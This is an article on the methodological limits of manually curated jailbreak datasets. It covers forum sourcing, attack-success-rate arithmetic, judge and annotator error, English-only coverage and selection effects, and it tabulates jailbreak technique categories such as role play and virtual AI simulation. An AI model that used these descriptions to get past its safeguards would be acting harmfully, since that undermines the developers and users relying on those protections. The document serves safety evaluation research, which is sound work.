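# Limits of manually curated jailbreak datasets: online sources, English-only coverage and annotator bias

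## How jailbreak datasets are collected and scored

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests. A jailbreak prompt is text written to get a model to answer anyway. People have posted these prompts online since shortly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Researchers soon began collecting them into datasets, mostly by hand and mostly in English, and testing models on them to see how well the safeguards held.

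As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to bake a lemon cake. A user asks for the recipe and the model refuses. The user then pastes in a jailbreak prompt, a page of text that sets up a fictional scene with a blank in the middle, and types the cake question into the blank. The cake question is the payload, the forbidden request that the jailbreak prompt carries. If the model gives the recipe, the jailbreak worked.

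Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, used the term this way, for a general template with a slot for the request. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, wrote p for the jailbreak prompt and q for the request, and sent the model p + q. Attacks that encode or reword the request itself are harder to split this way, because they have no separate template. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, covered both cases by treating any attack as a transformation that turns a plain harmful request into a different prompt.

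A jailbreak template that works with many payloads is called a universal jailbreak, but studies differ on how many it must work with. Yu and colleagues applied the term to four of their 448 prompts, which on average got past refusal more than half the time across three models and all their types of request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test in which participants had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) required a success rate above 75% in at least one of five areas of misuse. By that standard, their random search in July 2026 found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

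### Why researchers went to forums

In 2023 the most important models were closed. Outsiders could not inspect ChatGPT's workings, so they studied it by typing prompts, and hobbyists had the most practice at this. Yu and colleagues saw the "frontline" of jailbreaking in online forums and among hobbyists, and attributed this to the models' rapid development and to how easily anyone could use them in ordinary language. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Do Anything Now* that a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had drawn 12,800 members in six months. Researchers could copy what those people posted with little effort, which gave them attacks written outside the laboratory.

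Forums now play a smaller part. Timm and colleagues still read them, but for mechanisms rather than finished prompts, because they expect AI companies to patch any exact text that circulates widely. Forums can also disappear. Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak community in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025).

### From a forum post to a result

Making a dataset takes five steps: choosing the sources, extracting the prompts, deciding which are jailbreaks, pairing those with payloads and running them on models, and judging the responses. Shen and colleagues did all five in one study, so their choices are a convenient example. Much of the work can be automated, but at every step a person makes a decision that affects the final number.

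Researchers choose sources using search terms and cut-offs. Shen and colleagues ranked Reddit's forums by how many posts contained the word "ChatGPT" and kept three. For Discord, a chat platform whose users join separate servers by invitation, they searched a directory for the same word, looked through the 20 largest servers it returned, and kept six. A prompt that people shared only in a small server or under another model's name had little chance of entering the dataset. Liu and colleagues took all their prompts from a single website. These choices determine the sampling frame, the set of places and items from which a prompt could have entered the dataset.

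Forum posts mix jailbreak prompts with greetings, screenshots and boasting, which makes the prompts hard to extract. Shen and colleagues wrote pattern-matching code for the standard formats in which users share prompts, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results. Yu and colleagues dropped prompts that forum users had voted down, taking the votes as a sign that the prompts worked badly, but kept every variant of the famous ones. If the votes did reflect how well the prompts worked, the filter raised the average success rate of those that remained. Keeping the variants gave the best-known families of prompts more weight in every later count.

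Researchers then decide which of the collected prompts are jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues mostly relied on the posters, treating a post as a candidate if it had a tag such as "Jailbreak" or appeared in a forum devoted to the subject. This gave them 1,405 jailbreak prompts out of 15,140, and three people then checked a sample of 400. Liu and colleagues read their candidates and selected those written to get around ChatGPT's safety features. Researchers often then sort the prompts by technique using a codebook, a written list of categories with rules for applying them.

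In the fourth step, the researchers filled the blank in each template with a harmful request. Liu and colleagues wrote 40 questions themselves. Yu and colleagues proposed, debated and voted on questions, ending with 161. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, then checked the questions for relevance. The resulting success rates therefore describe attacks from forums combined with requests supplied by researchers, a pairing that perhaps no forum user ever tried.

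Running the prompts brings more choices: which models, which settings, how many repeats. Shen and colleagues picked five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters of similar jailbreaks, and put each of their 390 questions through all 55 prompts five times. That makes 107,250 attempts, an enormous test, though its main results rest on 55 of the 1,405 prompts. (They tested prompts from outside those clusters separately.)

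More recent projects choose payloads by a stricter procedure, which has its own side effects. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried about 12,000 harmful requests on 12 systems. They kept the requests that at least two systems had answered unsafely, ranked those by how many systems had answered safely, and had two reviewers choose 24 from the top 75 in each category of harm. This procedure favors requests that systems tend to answer safely without a jailbreak, which leaves room for a jailbreak to change the response. Maple and colleagues point out that the resulting set is not a random sample of harmful requests.

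Last, a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each response counts as a success. The rule matters as much as who applies it. Suppose the jailbroken model replies to the cake question with a paragraph on the history of lemon cakes. Shen and colleagues would count this as a failure, because their rule requires the response to answer the question, not just discuss the topic. Yu and colleagues had six annotators (people who label prompts or responses) grade each reply on four levels, from denial to detailed answer. They counted everything except an outright denial as a success, so the history paragraph would qualify. They argued that a model that fails to decline has already broken its policy.

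There is still no standard definition of a successful jailbreak, which Maple and colleagues give as one reason they could not always reproduce other researchers' published success rates. Their judge, a set of language models, separately scores whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. In most categories, a top score on either makes the response a violation. Compared with human labels, the judge marked 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as harmful.

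### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of either attempts or payloads that the judge counts as successes. These two rates can differ greatly on the same data, so ASRs are hard to compare unless each report states which one it uses.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt is tested on four payloads, with five attempts at each, and the judge finds four successes for payload A, one for B, one for C and none for D. Averaged over attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If a payload instead counts as broken once any attempt succeeds, the same responses give an ASR of 3 out of 4, or 75%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both versions and a third, which counts a payload as broken if any of several variants of the attack succeeds. If a second variant works on D, the ASR under this third version is 100%.

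For the any-attempt version, the number of tries drives the result. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once, even though the attack itself has not improved.

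The scores also depend on the judge. If two of the replies about payload D were vague and a new judge counted anything short of a refusal as a success, the two figures would rise from 30% and 75% to 40% and 100%. Real cases are more extreme. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack on three small open models that translates the request into languages for which models have little training data. A judge that only looked for stock phrases of refusal gave the attack an ASR of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

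An ASR also needs a baseline, because models sometimes answer forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues therefore ran all their questions without one as well, and on some topics the plain questions succeeded more often than the jailbreaks. In tests by Maple and colleagues, eight models gave unsafe responses to 18.65% of prompts under attack and to 11.08% of the same requests asked plainly. The attacks therefore added 7.57 percentage points, less than half of the 18.65%.

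### Agreement between annotators

People make the labels at several of these steps, so researchers check whether different people give the same ones. The simplest check is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree. Its weakness is that two people who label at random will also agree quite often, especially if one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

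Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Say two annotators sort 100 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts:

| | B: jailbreak | B: ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: jailbreak | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: ordinary | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 15 + 70 = 85 prompts, so p_o is 0.85. If A picked 20% of the prompts at random and B picked 25%, both would say "jailbreak" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of them and "ordinary" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so p_e is 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of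 disagreement. The annotators disagreed on 15 prompts, which is 0.43 times the 35 expected by chance, and 1 − 0.43 is 0.57. Related measures such as Fleiss' kappa, for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha define chance slightly differently.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. If each annotator had labelled half of the prompts as jailbreaks, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In the check by Shen and colleagues, three labellers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, close to perfect, on a sample of 400 prompts. Half of those prompts were jailbreaks, compared with about 9% of the whole collection. A sample with the natural mix would probably have produced a lower kappa.

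A high kappa also doesn't measure whether the shared answer is right, since annotators with the same training and blind spots will agree on the same mistakes. Annotators can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. Nine reviewers who labelled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues reached agreement of 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores that determine the verdict. A single reviewer labelled the other 819 responses.

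### Four kinds of claim

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new attack succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 40% for an older one. The new attack indisputably succeeded more often in that experiment, but calling it better requires assumptions about requests nobody tested and about what "better" means. Researchers draw four kinds of conclusion from jailbreak datasets, and some go much further beyond the data than others.

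The most modest claim a jailbreak dataset can support is that an attack exists. One success proves it, however the prompt was found, provided the judge scored the response correctly. A hand-picked dataset is therefore good evidence for this claim, but it does not show how reliably the attack works, as Nguyen and colleagues stress.

Claims about how common something is need much more support. Liu and colleagues found that 97.44% of their 78 prompts, which came from one website in the spring of 2023, relied on some form of pretending. To apply that figure to jailbreaking in general, a researcher would have to argue that the website resembles the target population, meaning the prompts, users and languages they want to draw a conclusion about.

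Researchers also rank models and attacks, which requires comparable runs. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on rewording led one based on fictional scenes by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five responses each, which also meant cutting the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

Liu and colleagues drew the boldest conclusion from those same 78 prompts, that the ten categories in their taxonomy encompass all existing prompts. A single prompt that fits none of the ten would refute this, and searching only one website is a poor way to look for one. Maple and colleagues are more careful. They claim to test at least one technique from each category of their taxonomy and say explicitly that they do not cover every variant.

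Three features of manually curated jailbreak datasets can weaken the conclusions drawn from them. First, people who post jailbreaks publicly may write different prompts from people who keep theirs private. Second, an English-only dataset provides no direct evidence about how attacks or safeguards work in other languages, such as Hindi or Swahili. Third, a few annotators, often the researchers themselves, decide which prompts count as jailbreaks and which replies count as harmful, and other annotators might decide differently.

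## Measurement theory: what a dataset can stand for

People usually want an attack success rate (ASR) to apply beyond the prompts a researcher ran. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where the three-year survival rate matters because doctors can use it to learn about other patients. A careful doctor would still ask who took part and whether three-year survival is the right thing to measure. Social scientists developed measurement theory for such questions because they often study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. Chouldechova and colleagues apply it to jailbreaking.

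### What an attack success rate estimates

They want researchers to begin with a threat model, which has three parts:

- the success criteria, a precise rule for which responses to a request are truly undesirable
- the goal distribution, which describes how likely each harmful request is to come up
- the conditions, such as the attack method, what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has

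In the lemon cake example, the success criteria might require the response to give quantities and an oven temperature. The goal distribution might be the cake questions customers actually type, and the conditions might allow one attempt through the public website.

These choices, together with a rule for combining repeated attempts, define the attack success probability, which is the chance that the attack truly succeeds on a request drawn from the goal distribution. Researchers cannot measure this probability directly, so they estimate it with the ASR, using a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and an actual judge in place of the ideal criteria.

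An accurate estimate can still be useless if the criteria are bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which a researcher could measure perfectly without learning anything about safety.

Many researchers don write down their criteria. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model used as a judge. Without stated criteria, readers have nothing to check the model's judgments against.

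In this framework, Chouldechova and colleagues define a distribution over harmful requests and treat the attack method as given. Studies that use forum-sourced datasets also need to define the population of jailbreak prompts, because a success rate of, say, 40% for forum jailbreaks is an average over both prompts and requests. That population could be all the jailbreak prompts people write, all those they post, or the few that most users copy.

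### Comparing like with like

One of the two requirements Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing ASRs is conceptual coherence, meaning the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, if one treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that doesn't show that the first treatment is better.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak method, which varies a model's settings and samples many responses, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an attack that searches for an effective string of characters. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% allowed only one response. Even if each try had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

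To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a small model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests, the best scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that repeating a plain request can be competitive with using a jailbreak.

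Comparisons between topics have a similar problem. If a dataset's adult-content questions are mild and its hate-speech questions are extreme, a higher ASR for adult content may reflect only how people wrote the questions. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable when each set of questions follows what real users ask. The difference in ASR then describes how the system behaves in use, though it doesn't show that one safeguard is inherently weaker.

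Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that most attacks have adjustable settings, such as the template or the number of conversation rounds, and that success varies substantially with them. They want researchers to report the spread of success rates across settings. Famous forum prompts pose the same difficulty because they circulate in many edited versions, and testing one version may reveal little about the others.

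### Where the three weaknesses enter

The other requirement is measurement validity, the extent to which a number measures what it is said to measure. An attack success rate (ASR) can lack validity because the prompts don't represent the population of interest, or because the judge doesn't apply the true criteria. The three weaknesses of manually curated jailbreak datasets, which are reliance on online sources, English-only coverage and annotator bias, are failures of these kinds.

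Collecting jailbreaks from forums makes the sample differ from the target population, and covering only English leaves out part of that population. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an intelligence test given in a language that some of the children don't speak, so the scores don't measure the same thing for every child. They also discuss measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French are both official languages. Researchers there would need one definition of toxic speech but different procedures for finding it in each language and culture. By that reasoning, translating an English jailbreak dataset word for word may not be enough to cover other languages.

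Annotator bias makes judgments depart from the true criteria, partly because annotators have gaps in their knowledge. While labelling responses, Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Annotators' choices also affect the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues audited a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that some did not violate the policies behind them under any reasonable reading.

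### How judge errors change the rate

The effect of an imperfect judge follows from a short calculation. Let a be the true success rate. A judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes it marks as successes, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of real failures it marks as successes. Real successes make up a fraction a of the responses and contribute TPR × a to the ASR. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). On average, then,

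$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. The judge is 80% accurate on both, so a researcher who checked only its accuracy would see no problem. But it misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B, which makes B look 14 percentage points more vulnerable.

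Wan and colleagues found a real case. They ran one automated attack on two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight judges. Human labels put the success rates at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, and six judges also had the models within a point of each other. One classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews, but only five of the 22 on Llama 2. The moderation tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. (The human labels came from a single annotator, and the classifier's gap between the models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.)

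False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected ASR is 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, and most of the apparent successes are false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern for content moderation. Repeated attempts make the problem worse because each response is another chance for the judge to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 responses each, even if every response was harmless.

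If researchers know the error rates, they can run the formula backwards:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example above, it gives the true rate for both systems: (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B. But it requires the judge's error rates on each system. If the researcher measured them only on A and used them for B too, the corrected figure for B would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

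*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this with AI judges grading biology answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and applying a shared correction to both models put it 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately with the same formula gave a range too wide to be useful.

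The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues shows how badly error rates can transfer even within one project. Their judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses on the human-labelled set. If it had done the same in the benchmark itself, the expected ASR would have been at least 37.9%, however the systems behaved. The reported ASR was 18.65%, which the correction would turn into a true success rate of about −42%. The judge must have flagged safe responses far less often in the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to score. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may vary between attacks, systems and conditions.

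Researchers estimate the judge's true and false positive rates by comparing its labels with human labels. If the annotators share a bias, using these estimates to correct the attack success rate moves it toward the rate the annotators would report, which may be no closer to the rate under the true criteria.

### When people post only what worked

Selection on the outcome means keeping items because they succeeded. Forums invite it, since a jailbreak that failed is rarely worth a post.

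In an invented example, users write 1,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 100 are strong and work 90% of the time, while 900 are weak and work 10% of the time. The average success rate is 18%. Each user tries their prompt once and posts it only if it works, so 90 strong prompts and 90 weak ones reach the forum. A researcher who trusted the posters would conclude that all 180 prompts work. Running them again on the same model would give an ASR of 50%, because most of the weak prompts that worked once would fail the second time.

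The retest removes the luck, but 50% is still far above 18%, because strong prompts make up half of the forum and only a tenth of everything written. In general, if each prompt's chance of being posted equals its chance of working, the expected ASR on a retest is

$$\text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}$$

where the mean and variance describe the success rates of all the prompts that users wrote. In the example this is 0.18 + 0.0576 / 0.18 = 0.50. The overestimate disappears only if every prompt works equally well.

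Whether 50% is wrong depends on the question. It is a large overestimate of how easily people can write a jailbreak, but it is the right number for what an unskilled user could do by copying prompts from the forum.

A dataset of posted prompts can also underestimate the ASR of prompts that people keep private. AI companies can read forums, so a posted prompt may stop working while similar private prompts still succeed. This could happen if a researcher collects prompts in March and tests them in September.

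Researchers can also introduce selection by trying many attacks and reporting the best result. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the best score generally rises with the number of attacks tried, and they distinguish an attack's score on the requests used to select it from its score on new requests. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues chose the settings that gave each attack the highest attack success rate (ASR) on about 15 requests, then excluded those requests from the results. This guards against settings that suit only those requests. However, one of the three models used to choose the settings was also in the final test, and they acknowledge that this may overstate its vulnerability.

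### When English stands in for every language

An ASR across several languages is a weighted mean. If w is each language's share of the target population and a is its success rate, then

$$a_{\text{all}} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_ka_k$$

The table shows two invented cases. In the first, safety training has worked less well outside English. In the second, the model understands complicated jailbreak prompts poorly in other languages, so the prompts often fail.

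| | Share of attempts | ASR with weaker safeguards outside English | ASR with weaker comprehension outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Hindi | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Swahili | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| All three | 100% | 19% | 22% |

An English-only study would report 10% in the first case, 9 points too low, and 30% in the second, 8 points too high. The size of the error is the share of attempts in other languages multiplied by the gap between the English rate and the average rate for the other languages. English data cannot show how large that gap is, or even whether it is positive or negative. Only experiments that make the same requests in several languages can measure it.

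The choice of weights also needs to be justified. Weighting each language by its share of ordinary users would suit a study of everyday harm, but a determined attacker can pick whichever language works best. For that attacker, the relevant figure in the first case is Swahili's 40%, not the mean of 19%.

Judge errors can also differ by language. If the judge in the first case recognised only half of the successful replies in Swahili and made no other errors, the measured Swahili rate would drop to 20% and the overall rate to 15%. The researcher would miss much of the problem even after collecting prompts in all three languages.

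### What a larger sample can and cannot fix

More data reduces random error. If the true rate is 50%, an ASR will usually land within about 10 points of its expected value with 100 independent responses, and within one point with 10,000. But the expected value doesn't change, because the judge-error formula doesn't depend on the number of responses. In the example with systems A and B, a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

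Even chance is a serious problem when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies what it means when a test finds no failures at all. If a model gives a harmful response to a fraction p of prompts, the probability of seeing none in n independent prompts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59.4% of the time. Getting that probability below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

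Kaur also asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher thinks a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and considers the two equally likely. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%.

Kaur proves two theorems that generalise this. Given a maximum number of prompts and a required strength of evidence, there is a threshold failure rate. A test within that maximum that finds no failures can provide the required evidence for failure rates above the threshold but not below it. If the maximum is 100,000 prompts and a clean result must at least halve the odds that the failure rate is p rather than half of p, the threshold is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and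 goes back to 1983. The conclusion is partly a defense of benchmarks, because a few hundred prompts are often enough for common failures.

These results assume independent prompts, which is a poor assumption for jailbreak datasets. When prompts come in families of similar texts, a model that resists one will often resist the rest. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by

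$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it matters for forum data, where people copy and edit the same famous prompts. The 55 prompts behind the main results of Shen and colleagues, for example, came from just 11 clusters.

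Adding more prompts does not fix a mismatch between a test and real use. Kaur shows that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the researcher has grounds for linking the two. In the proof, a model fails only on prompts that the test almost never includes and that real users send almost all the time. The test would probably find no failures, however large it was. Similarly, a model could handle a million English prompts without a failure and still fail on every request in Swahili.

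Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark to 9,089 real chat messages. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real messages. Most people in ordinary chats aren't attacking the model, which weakens this evidence against the benchmarks. A comparison with real attacks would be better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

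### Proving that an attack exists

The best defense of hand-gathered datasets is that some conclusions don't need a representative sample. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize people who turn red-teaming results into rates and compare them, but they exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find examples of bad behavior, including kinds nobody had thought to look for.

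Selection on the outcome is an advantage when a dataset is used to prove that vulnerabilities exist. A developer looking for vulnerabilities in a model should want the prompts that worked for someone, and forum users have already done much of the searching. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the prompts are all in English or that the people who posted them are unusual.

Kaur's analysis supports this use. If a testing procedure has a 1% chance of producing a false discovery, a reproducible harmful response is about 100 times as likely from a model that can produce such responses as from one that can't. Finding no harmful responses is almost no evidence about whether a model can produce them, because tests of a model that rarely does would usually find none either.

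One could also argue that success rates hardly matter for the worst harms, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Every success in a forum-sourced dataset is therefore worth taking seriously. But even if a developer patches every prompt in the dataset and the ASR falls to zero, an attacker with a different prompt or language may still get through.

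## What was collected from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites

Any percentage computed on a forum-sourced dataset depends on which prompts the collectors included. Liu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all gathered their prompts in roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, mostly from people trying to break versions of it that OpenAI has since replaced. Their papers describe the collection in enough detail to work out much of what it missed.

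### Where the prompts came from

Liu and colleagues used a single website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors voted on how well each prompt worked against ChatGPT. The site claimed to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet, and Liu and colleagues considered it a reliable source. They began with prompts from February 11, 2023, and had 78 by April 27. When Shen and colleagues copied the same site, which stopped updating after May 2023, they got 79. Liu and colleagues' dataset is therefore nearly a complete copy of one small website. They wrote that other jailbreak prompts online were similar to theirs "to some extent", but gave no figures.

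Yu and colleagues searched more widely, collecting 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, pages on GitHub, personal blogs, three Reddit forums and two Discord communities. Shen and colleagues had 14 sources, at least six of which seem to be the same: Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, two of the Reddit forums and, judging by the names, both Discord communities. If one technique dominates all three datasets, that is weaker evidence than the same result from three separate surveys would be, because the researchers were partly counting the same posts.

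Shen and colleagues published the yield of each source. (Names of Reddit forums begin with "r/".)

| Source | Prompts collected | Labelled as jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | 176 | 176 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | 654 | 24 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 225 | 225 |
| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| FlowGPT | 8,754 | 405 |
| AIPRM, a browser extension | 3,930 | 25 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 79 | 79 |
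| Two existing datasets | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 15,140 | 1,405 |

### From 168,687 posts to 425 prompts

Shen and colleagues ranked Reddit's forums by the word "ChatGPT" and chose r/ChatGPT (2.3 million accounts), r/ChatGPTPromptGenius (97,500) and r/ChatGPTJailbreak (13,500). They downloaded 168,687 posts from two archives of Reddit, covering each forum from its creation to the end of November 2023. They treated a post in the first two forums as a possible jailbreak if its author had tagged it "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", and included every post from r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a possible jailbreak.

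Their code then extracted prompts that followed each forum's usual layout, such as a table. The 1,602 posts in r/ChatGPTJailbreak yielded 225 prompts, or about one for every seven posts. Many of the other posts were presumably questions, complaints and news, but this step probably missed prompts that users pasted as loose text or as screenshots. The tag rule also excluded any jailbreak in r/ChatGPT whose author forgot the tag. The three forums together yielded 425 jailbreak prompts.

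On Discord, the researchers selected six of the 20 largest servers in their search results and copied every post up to December 25, 2023 from the channels set aside for collecting prompts. They did not collect conversations elsewhere on the servers, where people may have developed the prompts. A few people could also strongly influence the dataset. Three accounts on the Spreadsheet Warriors server supplied 61 jailbreak prompts, more than twice as many as the researchers found on AIPRM, which had a million users.

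For the websites, they again relied on labels. They took FlowGPT prompts that users had tagged "jailbreak", AIPRM prompts with that word in the title, description or text, and everything on Jailbreak Chat.

Because these rules differed, the overall proportion of jailbreaks (1,405 of 15,140, or 9.3%) is a poor estimate of how common jailbreaks are among the prompts people share. The proportion was 4.6% on FlowGPT, 42% on Discord and 100% in r/ChatGPT, apparently because the researchers collected only posts with the two jailbreak tags from that subreddit. Including another large general-purpose website would have lowered the overall figure, even if people were posting the same prompts.

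### Dropping what users voted down

Yu and colleagues excluded prompts with negative votes and so selected on the outcome. This added to the selection that occurs when people post only their successes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 200 strong jailbreak prompts that work 70% of the time and 300 weak ones that work 20% of the time. The average success rate is 40%. Users vote down 20 of the strong prompts and 150 of the weak ones. The 180 strong and 150 weak prompts that remain have an average success rate of 47%. A researcher who tests only those will overestimate how vulnerable ChatGPT is to the forum's prompts.

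The filter can also distort counts of techniques. If most of the weak prompts used the same technique, that technique would look rarer in the dataset than it was on the forum.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered because Yu and colleagues do not say how many prompts they dropped. Votes are also a noisy measure, since someone might vote a prompt down because it is crude, copies an older one, or has stopped working. The filter didn't leave only strong prompts. When Yu and colleagues tested the remaining prompts on three models, the average share of responses that were not outright refusals ranged from 20% to 29%, depending on the technique.

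Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that popularity is a weak guide to effectiveness, although they proposed that effective prompts spread between platforms while others soon vanish. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups and 41.0% for the same questions without any jailbreak. Of those 129 prompts, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time, so a researcher who collects only widely shared prompts will miss some that work just as well.

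Yu and colleagues also limited their study to prompts that read as natural, logically structured language, so their dataset excludes attacks that rely on garbled text or strange strings of characters.

### What techniques the prompts use

Yu and colleagues sorted their prompts into five categories using a codebook:

| Category | What the prompt does | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Tells the model to imitate another AI, or a version of itself with other rules | 218 | 49% |
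| Role play | Sets up a character or a fictional scene | 141 | 31% |
| Structured response | Dictates the form of the answer, such as program code | 42 | 9% |
| Hybrid strategies | Combines several of the others | 37 | 8% |
| Disguised intent | Presents the request as research or a joke | 10 | 2% |

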